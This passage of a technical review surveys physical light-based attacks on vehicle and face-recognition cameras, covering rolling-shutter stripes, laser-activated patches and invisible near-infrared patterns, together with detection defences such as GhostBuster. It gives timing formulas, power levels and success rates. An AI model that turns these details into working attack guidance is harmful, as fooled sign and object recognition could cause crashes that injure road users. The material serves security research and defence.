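Sensors with a large and a small photodiode in each pixel might avoid the problem, because they record bright and dark areas at the same time. Domeke and colleagues don't expect FLASH to work directly on these sensors, but they didn't test any. Such a sensor could in principle keep HDR's protection against a steady beam without becoming vulnerable to pulses.

### Emergency lights

Bright flashing lights also appear on the road without an attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied them in *PaniCar* after 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted blue and red emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on, using the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They then ran four widely used object detectors on the video.

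With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell with the flashes, and those of three detectors dropped below 0.4. In one pair of images, the score from the detector SSD fell from 0.98 to 0.03. A system that ignores detections below a threshold such as 0.5 would repeatedly stop detecting the car. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem. The effect also appeared in video from other driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark. The researchers attribute it to flare from the lights.

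The experiment shows that ordinary emergency lights can disturb common detectors, but not that they caused the crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, and investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, did tell the team that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover adversarial changes to the environment, but this does not address accidental interference from emergency lights.

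Existing flare-removal programs made images look better but barely improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. The team therefore built Caracetamol, which combines the original detector with a second one retrained on images of emergency vehicles. A neural network removes the flare from each frame before the second detector receives it. The original detector still receives the unaltered frame, so the system keeps any detection that flare removal would have erased. On YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, average confidence rose by 0.20 and the lower bound of confidence by 0.33, and the system ran at 30 to 50 frames per second.

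## Flickering light and the rolling shutter

A rolling-shutter camera can record stripes from a flickering lamp that looks steady to people. People stop seeing flicker at 50 to 90 flashes a second, according to *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have used such stripes to hide objects from detectors, change the apparent colour of traffic lights and make classifiers misread signs. How much an attacker can control depends mainly on how closely the lamp's timing matches the camera's.

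### From flicker to stripes

Suppose that each row of the sensor starts its exposure a short time Δ after the row above, and that each collects light for an exposure time *T*. If the first row starts at time zero, row *y* collects light from *y*Δ to *y*Δ + *T*. Sayles and colleagues use this to calculate the value of the pixel in column *x* and row *y*:

$$I(x,y)=I_{\text{amb}}(x,y)+I_{\text{lamp}}(x,y)\,g(y),\qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{T}\int_{y\Delta}^{y\Delta+T}f(t)\,dt$$

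*I*<sub>amb</sub> is the picture in ambient light alone, and *I*<sub>lamp</sub> is what the lamp would add if it shone at full power throughout. The lamp's output at time *t* is *f*(*t*), on a scale from 0 to 1, and *g*(*y*) is its average during the exposure of row *y*. A person sees constant brightness because the eye averages the flicker over many cycles, but the camera averages it over a much shorter time, so *g* differs from row to row. Since *g* is constant along each row, the stripes are always parallel to the rows. A lamp with separate red, green and blue LEDs can produce stripes of different colours.

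Köhler and colleagues worked out how many rows a single pulse of length *T*<sub>on</sub> reaches:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{T-o}{\Delta}\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{T_{\text{on}}+o}{\Delta}\right\rceil-1$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and *o* is the time since the latest row started its exposure, which is between zero and Δ. The first term counts the rows already collecting light when the pulse begins. The second counts the latest of those rows again, plus every row that starts before the pulse ends, so the formula subtracts one.

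With an exposure of 1 millisecond (1,000 microseconds), a delay of 15 microseconds between rows and a pulse of 500 microseconds that begins just as a row starts, the two fractions are 66.7 and 33.3. They round up to 67 and 34, and the formula gives 100 rows. Dividing the combined 1,500 microseconds of exposure and pulse by 15 gives the same answer. Rounding down would give 98, because it would leave out rows that catch only the first or last few microseconds of the pulse.

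An attacker who can't synchronise with the camera doesn't know *o*. Köhler and colleagues therefore also give bounds, which in this case are 99 and 101 rows. The bounds are slightly loose, because the true count is 100 for almost every value of *o*, 99 in one exact alignment, and never 101.

About 33 rows in the middle of the band receive the whole pulse, and about 33 on either side receive only part of it, so the band has soft edges.

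The number of bands in each frame is the light's frequency *f* divided by the frame rate *F*. Some sensors also scan rows that they leave out of the finished picture, and any bands that fall there are invisible, so the full formula is

$$N_{\text{bands}}=\frac{f}{F}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{visible}}}{N_{\text{rows}}}$$

One surveillance camera in the study records 25 frames a second. The team estimates that it scans 2,160 rows per frame to produce a picture with 1,080 rows. A laser that flashes 750 times a second flashes 30 times per frame but leaves only 15 visible bands, because half of the scanned rows don't appear in the picture.

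### Why stripes blur and drift

Long exposures blur the stripes because neighbouring rows collect mostly the same light. In the worked case, 67 rows are being exposed at any moment, so even an instantaneous flash would reach all of them. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it would reach 667 rows.

Repeated flashes also average out. Suppose a lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and is on for half of each cycle. With an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, some rows record the lamp at full brightness and others don't record it at all. With an exposure of exactly 1 millisecond, every row receives the same half-cycle of light and the stripes vanish. At 10.25 milliseconds, the rows receive between 48.8 and 51.2 percent of the lamp's full output, a difference that is hard to see. (The rotating infrared display in Kühr and colleagues (2026), *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, relies on the opposite effect,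 because its moving lights have to blend into a picture.)

Stripes stay still only if the lamp flashes a whole number of times per frame. On a camera that records 30 frames a second, a 750 Hz lamp flashes exactly 25 times per frame, so the bands appear in the same rows each time. At 751 Hz, each flash comes slightly earlier in the frame than in the frame before. On a sensor that reads from top to bottom, earlier flashes land on higher rows, so the pattern moves up by one band spacing every second. Guo and colleagues also describe a faster lamp's bands as rolling up, although Köhler and colleagues describe them as scrolling down. Small errors in the camera's clock matter less. If its true rate is 30.0025 frames a second, the 750 Hz pattern takes 16 seconds to drift by one spacing.

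Matching the frequency stops the drift but doesn't determine where the stripes settle. To place them on a particular object, the attacker also has to know when each frame begins.

### An unsynchronised laser

Köhler and colleagues worked without this knowledge. They aimed a flickering laser at the camera and did not control where the bands fell. The attacker controls the laser's frequency and pulse length, but does not have to aim it more precisely than for ordinary blinding.

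The team pointed cameras at a printed picture of a busy junction. All seven rolling-shutter cameras, from cheap home models to an iPhone 7, recorded bands, but a CCD camera with a global shutter did not. On two of the seven, the row formula closely matched the measured band height. An attacker would have to estimate the exposure time from the light level. A bad estimate could make a band more than four times as tall as planned, but about 70 percent of the errors stayed within a factor of two.

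The figures for hidden objects come from a simulation. The researchers recorded bands in a dark enclosure and added them to frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered frame sufficiently overlapped the box the detector had drawn in the original.

For the same total laser time, many narrow bands hid more objects than a few broad ones. At 750 Hz with the longest pulses, the attack hid up to 90 percent of the objects found by the SSD detector and up to 65 percent of those found by Faster R-CNN, a slower detector. The 90 percent figure conflicts with the paper's abstract, which gives a maximum of 75 percent, and with its conclusion, which attributes that maximum to SSD.

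At the longest pulse length, even these narrow bands put some laser light in more than half of the picture's rows. By the row formula, each pulse reached about 40 rows, and a new pulse began every 72 rows.

The simulation used exposures from 32 microseconds, which the surveillance camera automatically set on a sunny day, to 200 microseconds, its setting under cloud. The shorter exposures collected less laser light and left more objects visible. In near-darkness, the exposure becomes too long and the bands merge. The simulation left out automatic focus and exposure control, although the team found that most of its laser settings didn't trigger them.

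In a driving simulator, Guo and colleagues report, the attack also noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists.

The bands are harder to detect automatically than blinding. Köhler and colleagues tested a simple alarm that compares each frame with the previous one and flags large changes. When set to raise no false alarms, it caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 percent of the rolling-shutter attacks in one configuration.

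### Stripes computed for a chosen label

A year earlier, Sayles and colleagues shone light on the object instead of into the lens. In their scenario, the attacker controls a lamp in the room, such as a hacked smart bulb, and can switch the attack off by making the lamp shine steadily. The flicker doesn't have to be synchronized with the camera, because the team computed a signal that works wherever the stripes fall in the image.

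The signal repeats with a period as long as the camera takes to capture one image. If the lamp starts at the wrong moment, the same stripes appear in the same order, but shifted, and those that leave the bottom of the picture return at the top. The program starts with a random light signal and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random shift, a random view of the object and random errors in colour.
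2. It predicts the striped picture with the equation for *I*(*x*, *y*).
3. It calculates how to change the light so that the classifier moves towards the chosen label, and adjusts the signal.

The team photographed objects with a phone camera that reads a row in about 10 microseconds. The classifier received a smaller version of each picture, in which each row represented 12 original rows, so changing the light more often than every 120 microseconds had no benefit.

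Stripes can't imitate an arbitrary object, so the researchers couldn't choose target labels freely. They first ran an untargeted attack to find which unrelated labels the classifier tended to give, then targeted those. In simulation, targeted attacks on an image of a coffee mug succeeded in 99 percent of trials for "perfume" and 79 percent for "ping-pong ball". Attacks to get a rifle labelled "binoculars" succeeded in only 35 percent.

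In physical tests with a mug, the attack produced the chosen label in about 94 percent of photographs at exposures of 1/750 second or less, but it stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. The often-quoted rate of 84 percent comes from 167 photographs taken from different angles at 1/2000 second. At 1/750 second, with a signal computed for that exposure, the rate was 72 percent.

These exposures limit where the attack could work. Köhler and colleagues estimate exposure time by dividing a camera-specific constant by the light level. For their surveillance camera the constant is 0.25 lux-seconds, so the exposure would be about 0.5 milliseconds in a 500-lux office but 5 milliseconds in a 50-lux room, which is too long. Brighter ambient light shortens the exposure but also weakens the lamp's effect, so the attacker needs a room bright enough for a short exposure and a lamp that supplies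 a large share of the light. Sayles and colleagues computed separate signals for different light levels and exposures, and propose switching between them during an attack.

### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, also aimed a laser at the camera, but specifically to attack traffic light recognition. The laser put a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the image, without changing the light itself, so that recognition software mistook red for green or green for red. The team built a model of laser interference from measurements and searched it for the most effective combinations of settings.

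The attack worked in consecutive frames against a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away. It could make a car run a red light or brake suddenly at a green one. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a paper on printed patches that attack traffic-light recognition, reports that turning green into red was a stronger attack than turning red into green. An unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision, but entering a junction on red is probably more dangerous.

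According to Guo and colleagues, the attacker took account of the camera's frame time when setting the laser's pulses but did not synchronise their start with the frames, and so could not choose the stripe's position. A traffic light occupies few rows of the image, and a stripe that stays above or below it does not change its colour. The attacker also has to keep the beam on the lens of a moving car.

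### GhostStripe and the moving car

Guo and colleagues, whose article extends a 2024 conference paper, lit a road sign from close by, so they didn't need to aim at the lens. Their system, GhostStripe, also accounts for the car's motion. As the car approaches, the sign moves and grows in the picture, so stripes that stay still on the sensor would slide across the sign.

With the lens and sensor tested, a 75-centimetre sign would cover about 94 image rows at 32 metres and 300 at 10 metres. A roadside device measures the car's position. From this, the system calculates which rows contain the sign, then delays and stretches the light signal to match them. The attacker needs the camera's specifications and either the sign classifier's weights or a copy of the classifier to query.

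GhostStripe has two versions. GhostStripe1 matches the flicker to the frame rate but cannot detect when a frame begins. The stripes therefore stay at a fixed but unpredictable height, which makes the attack untargeted. GhostStripe2 requires earlier access to the car, perhaps through a dishonest mechanic, to attach a sensor to the camera's power cable. The current in the cable rises briefly at regular points in each frame, so the sensor can trigger the lamp at the right time. This lets the attacker choose which wrong label the vision system produces.

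The team drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight. The car used the camera model that Baidu specifies in the reference design for its Apollo self-driving system. The table shows the average share of frames that the classifier misread when the attacker knew its weights.

| Light on the sign | Any wrong label | The chosen or most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | About 0% | About 0% |
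| Computed stripes, no timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

In GhostStripe1's best single run, the classifier gave the same wrong label in 94 percent of frames, a figure that is widely quoted. GhostStripe2's best run reached 97 percent. The averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

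The second row, which applies the method of Sayles and colleagues to a moving car, shows why timing matters. The classifier was wrong about half the time, but it kept changing its answer, and a car could treat those changes as a sign of a fault. Random stripes failed, although random bands hid most objects in Köhler and colleagues' simulation. A laser shining into the lens can cover much of the frame in intense light, while an LED only tints one sign.

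Exposure time was again the main limit. In a one-tenth scale laboratory version, GhostStripe2 worked at every distance with exposures of 1/750 second or less. At 1/500 second it worked within the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250 second (4 milliseconds) it never produced the chosen label, because most of the sign's rows collect much of the same light when the exposure is nearly as long as the time the camera takes to read the sign. That time is about 4.5 milliseconds for a 75-centimetre sign 20 metres away. Guo and colleagues argue that longer exposures are barely useful as a defence, since cars usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 second to avoid motion blur.

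The attack succeeded less often against a classifier that the attacker hadn't prepared for, and the drop was largest for the targeted version. With the car standing still, GhostStripe1 caused errors on a yield sign in 54.8 percent of frames when the attacker knew the weights, and in none when the attacker could only query the classifier. Bright light reduced the effect, most of all on a stop sign with reflective sheeting, which sent less of the LED's light towards a distant camera. Speed made no clear difference between 10 and 30 km/h.

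The team tested only sign recognition. A real car might also use map data or discard a label that conflicts with earlier frames. Guo and colleagues say they knew of no public driving software that acts on signs detected on the road.

### A laser that activates a printed patch

An attack on a sign can affect every passing car with a similar camera. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets only one car. It uses a printed patch that has no effect on a vision system until a laser aimed at the chosen car's camera puts a coloured band over the patch in the image. Together, the patch and band make the system miss an object, detect a false one or mislabel a real one. TPatch, an earlier method, activated its patch with sound, but only within about seven metres.

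The attacker controls both the patch and the laser. The laser's pulses determine the height and position of the band, so the attacker has to prepare on a camera of the same model. Exact placement matters less if the band is tall enough to cover the whole patch. In digital tests where the band covered only part of the patch, the attack still succeeded 42 percent of the time against the detector YOLOv5 and 32 percent against the classifier ResNet-50.

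Laser light also scatters inside the lens and leaves ripples and uneven patches of brightness. Earlier work had imitated these with Gaussian noise, but real scattering follows patterns that change with the angle of the beam. Liu and colleagues instead measured the scattering by averaging several frames with the laser off and several with it on, then subtracting one average from the other. They placed a black cloth in front of the camera to keep the pixels from saturating, because saturation would have hidden how much light the laser added.

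Their program alternates between adjusting the patch while sampling many possible bands and searching for the laser settings that work best with the new patch. In digital tests, the average success rate over four kinds of attack was 15.2 percent when the program optimised only the patch, 41.8 percent when it also optimised the laser, and 94.4 percent when measured scattering then replaced the artificial noise. The final gain therefore came from simulating the laser more realistically, and it does not measure performance on a road.

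The paper reports physical tests with a stationary car, four cameras and a laser 30 metres away. The average success rates were 99.8 percent for hiding an object, 88.4 percent for creating one and 90.3 percent for changing a label. These averages include tests with the laser off, which counted as successes if the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the rates were 99.6, 79.0 and 84.4 percent.

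For the moving tests, the team put the laser 50 metres from the car and drove towards the patch at 5 km/h, starting 15 metres away and ending 1 metre away. They recorded about 300 frames each time and reported the best consecutive stretch. The averages below cover three detectors, each attacked with a patch made for it.

| Attack | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
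| Hiding an object | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Creating an object | 83.3% | 64.3% | 44.4% |
| Changing a label | 68.7% | 51.0% | 34.4% |

Fifty frames last less than two seconds, so the paper's main figures are for short successes. Hiding lasted much longer than the other two effects, perhaps because green laser light removes the red that helps a detector recognise a stop sign.

The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car, but the patch has to be much closer. In the stationary tests the patch had almost no effect beyond 12 metres, where a 60-centimetre patch covers only about 30 by 30 pixels. At 50 km/h a car travels 12 metres in less than a second, so a false stop sign would appear very late.

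Faster driving made it harder to keep the laser on the lens. Between 10 and 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100 to 84 percent for hiding, from 85 to 52 percent for creating and from 69 to 32 percent for changing a label. These rates are based on all usable frames, of which there were only 25 at 50 km/h.

### Changing the shutter or the exposure

A global shutter removes the stripes, as Köhler and colleagues confirmed in a test of one CCD camera. But the added light still reaches the sensor, so a laser can still dazzle the camera and a coloured lamp can tint a sign. A global shutter also wouldn't necessarily protect HDR merging from pulsed light, since Domeke and colleagues point out that their attack doesn't rely on row-by-row readout. Global shutters are also more expensive, and replacing the cameras in existing cars would cost more than choosing different ones at the design stage.

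A cheaper option is to keep the rolling shutter but make its timing unpredictable. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan and colleagues proposed redesigning the shutter, and Liu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The camera could expose its rows in random order, which would scatter a band across the whole picture, or start each frame at a random row, which would move the band from frame to frame. Guo and colleagues also discuss shuffling the rows, but none of the three teams reports a test.

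Starting the readout at a random row would probably help most against attacks that need a stable stripe position, such as *Rolling Colors* and GhostStripe. It would do little against Köhler and colleagues' laser, which does not depend on position. It might also only partly stop computed stripes, which still fooled the sign classifier in about half of the frames without timing. Reading the rows in random order would break up the stripes more, but it could turn them into fine lines across the whole image, and narrow bands hid more objects than broad ones in the simulation. It would also give moving objects ragged edges, because the camera could capture neighbouring rows up to a full readout apart.

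Some car cameras have flicker-mitigating sensors, designed to cope with the many LED traffic lights and signs that flicker. A very short exposure can fall entirely between two pulses of such a light, making a lit signal look dark, so these sensors collect light for long enough to include at least one pulse. For a light that flickers 90 times a second, that takes about 11 milliseconds, far longer than the exposures at which the computed stripes worked. The longer exposure should therefore weaken stripes from much faster flicker. But a car at 50 km/h moves 15 centimetres in 11 milliseconds, which blurs nearby objects, and a camera that combines the long exposure with shorter ones could still record stripes in the short ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of flicker-mitigating sensors against these attacks.

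### Detecting and removing stripes

Software can be added to cameras that are already in use. Köhler and colleagues attached a small network to the first layer of an object detector, where the detector already responds to simple features such as edges. The added network distinguished striped from clean frames with 98.8 to 99.6 percent accuracy and increased processing time by at most 1.4 percent.

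The four versions tested raised between 0 and 11 false alarms on 3,560 test frames. If half of those frames were clean, 11 false alarms would be about one every seven seconds at 25 frames a second, so a car would need to wait for several positive frames before reacting. The test frames were simulated with bands from the same camera as the training frames.

Guo and colleagues' neural network detected every attacked sign in synthetic images but only 73.8 percent in pictures from the road. A simpler method, which looks for rows where the colour changes in the same direction all the way across the sign, detected 95.9 percent on the road and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of clean signs. They used the simpler method in their defence, GhostBuster (a separate system from the phantom detector GhostBusters).

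When GhostBuster detects stripes, a second network redraws the sign to remove them. The classifier correctly read 70.8 percent of the restored signs that it had previously misread. The classifier also read every clean sign correctly after restoration, so false alarms did little harm. Detection and restoration together took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer designed for vehicles, within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

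GhostBuster's protection was incomplete over whole drives. With it running, the share of frames the classifier misread fell below 20 percent in 52.9 percent of the trials and to zero in 5.8 percent. The trials replayed recordings of the original attack, so they didn't test stripes designed to evade the detector.

Another defense is to look for labels that change too often. Guo and colleagues built an alarm that measures how varied the labels are within 1.5 seconds. It caught nearly all the attacks that lacked timing control. But when set to raise false alarms on 0.2 percent of normal sequences, it missed 73.3 percent of the GhostStripe2 runs. A more sensitive setting, with 5.3 percent false alarms, still missed about 30 percent.

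Liu and colleagues tested retraining the detector on attacked images as a defence against the laser-activated patch. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 94.4 to 41.6 percent, but it also lowered the detector's score for ordinary accuracy from 45.4 to 34.5. Three existing patch detectors recognised at least 99 percent of activated patches but fewer than 5 percent of inactive ones, so they would raise an alarm during an attack but seldom find the patch beforehand. Liu and colleagues also consider them too slow for use while driving.

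Ordinary lighting complicates all of these checks. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BurstDeflicker*, note that the bands from mains-powered lamps also affect object detection and tracking. They built a collection of real and synthetic images for training software to remove the bands. Such software might also weaken an attacker's stripes, but a program trained on mains flicker would not necessarily remove bright, coloured ones. A detector that flags every stripe could react to harmless lamps, or to the coloured strips that electrical interference can cause. Guo and colleagues saw no stripes from street lamps on the signs they surveyed in one city, which suggests that false alarms from street lamps may be rare on roads. Their survey provides no evidence about tunnels or car parks.

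## Near-infrared light that cameras see and people do not

Near-infrared light is invisible to people, unlike a fast-flickering lamp, which still looks lit. An attacker can therefore leave a steady pattern on a road sign that only cameras record. Researchers have used near-infrared light to create false traffic lights, disguise faces and change how software reads signs. These attacks work only on cameras with a weak infrared-cut filter or none.

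### Why silicon responds, and what colour it records

A photon can release an electron in silicon if it carries at least about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon responds up to about 1,100 nanometres. A photon at 850 nanometres carries 1.46 electronvolts, more than the minimum, but the human eye hardly responds beyond about 760 nanometres.

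A pixel counts the electrons that light releases but does not record the light's wavelength. The colour filters above the pixels let some near-infrared light through, and the camera processes it as visible light. White balance can add to the resulting false colour, because many cameras amplify red and blue more than green. Suppose infrared light adds 40 units to each channel and the camera multiplies red by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.6. The picture gains 80 units of red, 40 of green and 64 of blue, which is a shade of magenta.

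The colour that near-infrared light produces in an image depends on the sensor, the wavelength and the surface. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested four cameras and recorded purple, magenta and orange. Their laser changed the blue channel most on one car camera. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, an infrared lamp changed the camera's red channel most.

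### Which cars lack the filter

Most consumer cameras have an infrared-cut filter because infrared light causes false colours in photographs. Some car makers leave it out so the camera collects more light at night. Zimmer and colleagues add that filters can make lane markings harder to detect, and that fitting them to the many cameras in a modern fleet costs money. The cost argument is the weaker one, since even cheap webcams usually have the filter.

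Manufacturers seldom publish which of their cameras lack an infrared filter. Sato and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the cameras in the Tesla Model 3 lack one. Zimmer and colleagues make the broader claim that most modern vehicles often lack one. Both teams cite *I Can See the Light* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), which tested infrared attacks on a Model 3. That experiment is good evidence about one model in 2021, but it can't support a claim about most cars or about the cameras Tesla has fitted since.

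There is some evidence that other makers' production systems respond to near-infrared light. The Mobileye C2-270 that Petit and colleagues tested in 2015 reacted strongly to infrared LEDs. Zimmer and colleagues name Mobileye and Mercedes as makers of infrared-sensitive systems and cite patents for such cameras, although a patent doesn't show that a company sells the product. Nobody has published what share of cars on the road respond to near-infrared light.

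### Infrared lamps aimed at the camera

The attack in *I Can See the Light* shines infrared lamps straight into a car's camera, which records the light as magenta even though people on the road can't see it. The researchers used the lamps to create false traffic lights and other nonexistent objects, and to spoil the picture shown to people inside the car. They tested the attack on the Tesla Model 3 and on a commercial platform for developing self-driving cars.

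They also used the lamps to interfere with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), software that many autonomous vehicles run. It picks out distinctive points in the scene and works out the vehicle's movement from how those points shift between frames. A magenta spot stands out, so the software can select it as one of these points. If an attacker then moves the lamp or turns it off, the software may misjudge where the car is. According to *The Invisible Danger*, a summary of the research by the security company VicOne, this part of the attack used several light sources on the road.

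A human driver can't see a near-infrared lamp, which weakens the usual assurance that an attentive driver will notice a false signal. However, the attacker has to keep the lamp pointed at a moving camera. Sato and colleagues report that the attack needed 30 watts at a distance of 12 metres.

### LEDs hidden in a cap

The face-recognition attack *Invisible Mask* (2018) avoids the problem of aiming because the attacker wears the light source. Three small infrared LEDs on the peak of a cap cast spots on the wearer's face. People nearby can't see the spots, but a camera without an infrared filter records them as bright patches. A program calculates where the spots should fall, and a calibration tool helps the wearer adjust the LEDs to match.

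The wearer can try to avoid recognition or to pass as someone else. *Invisible Mask* reports a 100 percent success rate for avoiding recognition. For impersonation, the program found a suitable set of spots in more than 70 percent of cases in a large study of face photographs. The team also carried out some impersonations physically, but the 70 percent figure covers only the computer search, not how often a wearer fooled a camera. The experiments are eight years old, and face-recognition models have changed a great deal since. The attack may be most relevant to security cameras that use infrared lamps at night, because they have to let infrared light in.

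### A laser spot on a road sign

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at the sign instead of the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to follow a moving car. Their attack resembles the visible laser-spot attacks described earlier, but a passer-by sees an unchanged sign. The attack is untargeted, and the attacker controls only the position, diameter and power of one round spot.

A laser spot is difficult to simulate because of speckle, a random pattern of bright and dark grains. The waves in a laser beam are in step, but a rough surface scatters them over slightly different distances, so they reinforce each other at some points and cancel out at others. The team photographed real spots at several sizes and powers and subtracted pictures of the unlit sign. They filled in the other sizes and powers with a neural network designed to turn pairs of similar photographs into slow-motion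 video, because averaging neighbouring photographs would have blurred the speckle away.

The program then searched for the spot that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct sign. It averaged the result over random changes in noise, brightness, rotation and shear. Indoors, with the laser and the camera three metres from the sign, the computed spots succeeded in every trial against all eight combinations of sign and model.

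Randomly placed spots provide a baseline for judging how much the search contributed. On the stop sign, they never succeeded against three of the four models tested and succeeded in 20 percent of trials against the fourth. On the speed limit sign, they succeeded in 10 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model. The model they fooled every time was already a weak detector, so the computed attack's 100 percent success rate against it means little.

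The often-quoted range of 25 metres is the distance from the laser to the sign. At 26 milliwatts, in tests with a speed limit sign and one classifier, the attack worked every time up to that distance and never beyond it. The car's camera has to be much closer to the sign. In the driving tests, the car started 12 metres from the sign and approached at 5, 8 or 13 km/h.

With the main test camera, the classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 99 percent of frames and the stop sign in 80 to 100 percent. The lowest figure, which the abstract gives as 80.5 percent, came from the stop sign in daytime tests at the highest speed. The stop sign was harder to attack because the infrared spot stood out less against red paint than against white. For the same reason, attacks on the speed limit sign also worked on three other classifiers, while those on the stop sign mostly didn't.

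Daylight made the attack harder. At about 980 lux, roughly the light on a very dull day, the team had to move the laser to within 1.5 metres of the sign and use up to 226 milliwatts. They expect strong sunshine to require more than 500 milliwatts, which would put the laser in the most hazardous class, and they did not test one that powerful. The attack's success also depended on the type of model. Against the detector YOLOv3, a spot computed for a camera six metres from the stop sign worked at six metres but not at four, five or seven.

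The researchers had removed the infrared filter from one of their two car cameras. The other is a model Baidu has used in its Apollo self-driving platform.

### A printed film and an infrared torch

A single round spot gives the attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. At night, the wrong label for the speed limit sign matched the one predicted by simulation in at most 31 percent of frames. In February 2026, Zimmer and colleagues presented an attack that gains this control by projecting a detailed pattern. They put a printed transparent film in front of an infrared torch, and the film's dark squares cast shadows on the sign. People cannot see the shadows because the blocked light is infrared.

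The camera records the sign's normal colours inside the shadows and shifted colours everywhere else. To predict the shift, the team uses a simple model for each colour channel *c*:

$$IR_c=VIS_c+\rho_c\,VIS_r$$

*VIS*<sub>c</sub> is the channel's value under ordinary light, *VIS*<sub>r</sub> is the red value at the same point, and *IR*<sub>c</sub> is the channel's value with the torch on. The factor ρ<sub>c</sub> is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. Suppose it is 0.4 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.2 for blue. A white area with red, green and blue values of 150 each becomes 210, 165 and 180, which is pink. A blue area with values of 20, 40 and 120 barely changes, to 28, 42 and 124.

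The model therefore uses a surface's red reflectance to estimate its infrared reflectance. This is reasonable because the two bands are adjacent, but the estimate can be wrong, since two paints that look the same to people can reflect infrared light quite differently. The team checked the model against photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp. Attacks succeeded every time on the real images and 88 to 94 percent of the time on the simulated ones, so the simulation slightly underestimated the attack's success.

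To find a pattern, the program places squares at random and queries the classifier for its scores. It then replaces some of the squares with new random ones, many at first and fewer later on, and keeps each change that moves the scores towards the attacker's goal. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

In simulated darkness, with 10 lux of ambient light, the attack changed German speed limits to the lowest limit in 96.1 percent of images and to the highest in 99.9 percent. Turning a stop sign into a chosen speed limit succeeded less often, 76.4 percent of the time, because the two signs look so different. That success rate fell to about 15 percent at 4,000 lux, which is still far dimmer than direct sunlight.

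For the physical tests, the torch stood two metres from the sign in ambient light of about 1,000 lux. The team prepared ten patterns for each goal. The first column of results gives the share of patterns that worked outdoors with a stationary camera. The other two give the share of frames in which the attack worked in video filmed from a car that started 30 metres away.

| Goal | Standing still | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
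|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a chosen lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a chosen higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In the moving tests, attacks that aimed for any wrong label had lower success rates than most attacks that aimed for a chosen one, although any wrong label should be an easier goal. The signs and patterns differed between goals, so the choice of sign probably explains part of the difference. In one recording of a targeted attack, the label flickered in only one of 163 frames, so software that looks for labels that change from frame to frame would have little to detect.

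The equipment cost less than $50, and setting it up took about 50 seconds once a pattern was ready. Brighter surroundings need a stronger lamp. In early tests, a 5-watt lamp worked up to 300 lux, while the 12-watt lamp used in the main experiments worked up to 1,100 lux. Car headlights had no significant effect, partly because European rules limit how much of their light may reach the height of a sign.

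The attacker may not be able to query the classifier in the target car. Zimmer and colleagues argue that patterns made for one model also fool others, and in digital tests they did in 56 to 77 percent of cases. Those tests counted any wrong label as a success, so they don't show that an attacker could make a second model give a chosen label. The team informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi, but tested only open models.

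### A rotating display in front of the sign

The film produces one fixed pattern, but in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, from June 2026, Kühr and colleagues built a display that an attacker can change or switch on remotely. Infrared LEDs sit on two blades that spin in front of the sign, fast enough to look almost transparent while the LEDs are off. When the LEDs are on, the camera's exposure blends their moving points of light into a solid shape, such as a full circle or two opposite wedges.

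The blending works only if the exposure lasts for at least one full turn:

$$t_{\text{exp}}\ge\frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

Here *t*<sub>exp</sub> is the exposure time and *f*<sub>rot</sub> is the number of turns per second. A display that turns 50 times a second needs an exposure of at least 20 milliseconds. Under the rule Köhler and colleagues measured for their surveillance camera, an exposure that long requires light of about 12 lux or dimmer. At the exposures of 1/500 second or less that Guo and colleagues consider usual for driving, the blades would have to turn at 30,000 revolutions per minute or faster. The attack therefore works only in dim light, unlike the striped-light attacks, which need short exposures and bright surroundings.

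The shapes are simple, but their position matters. To find good positions, the researchers pasted pictures of the display onto a photograph of the sign at every point of a grid, varied the size, angle and brightness, and counted the errors at each point. The method needs only the model's outputs. To test its value, they put a display in a poor position, over the letter S of a stop sign. It caused errors in at most 5.3 percent of frames at 5 and 10 metres but in 24 to 100 percent at 20 metres, so placement matters less when the sign is small in the picture.

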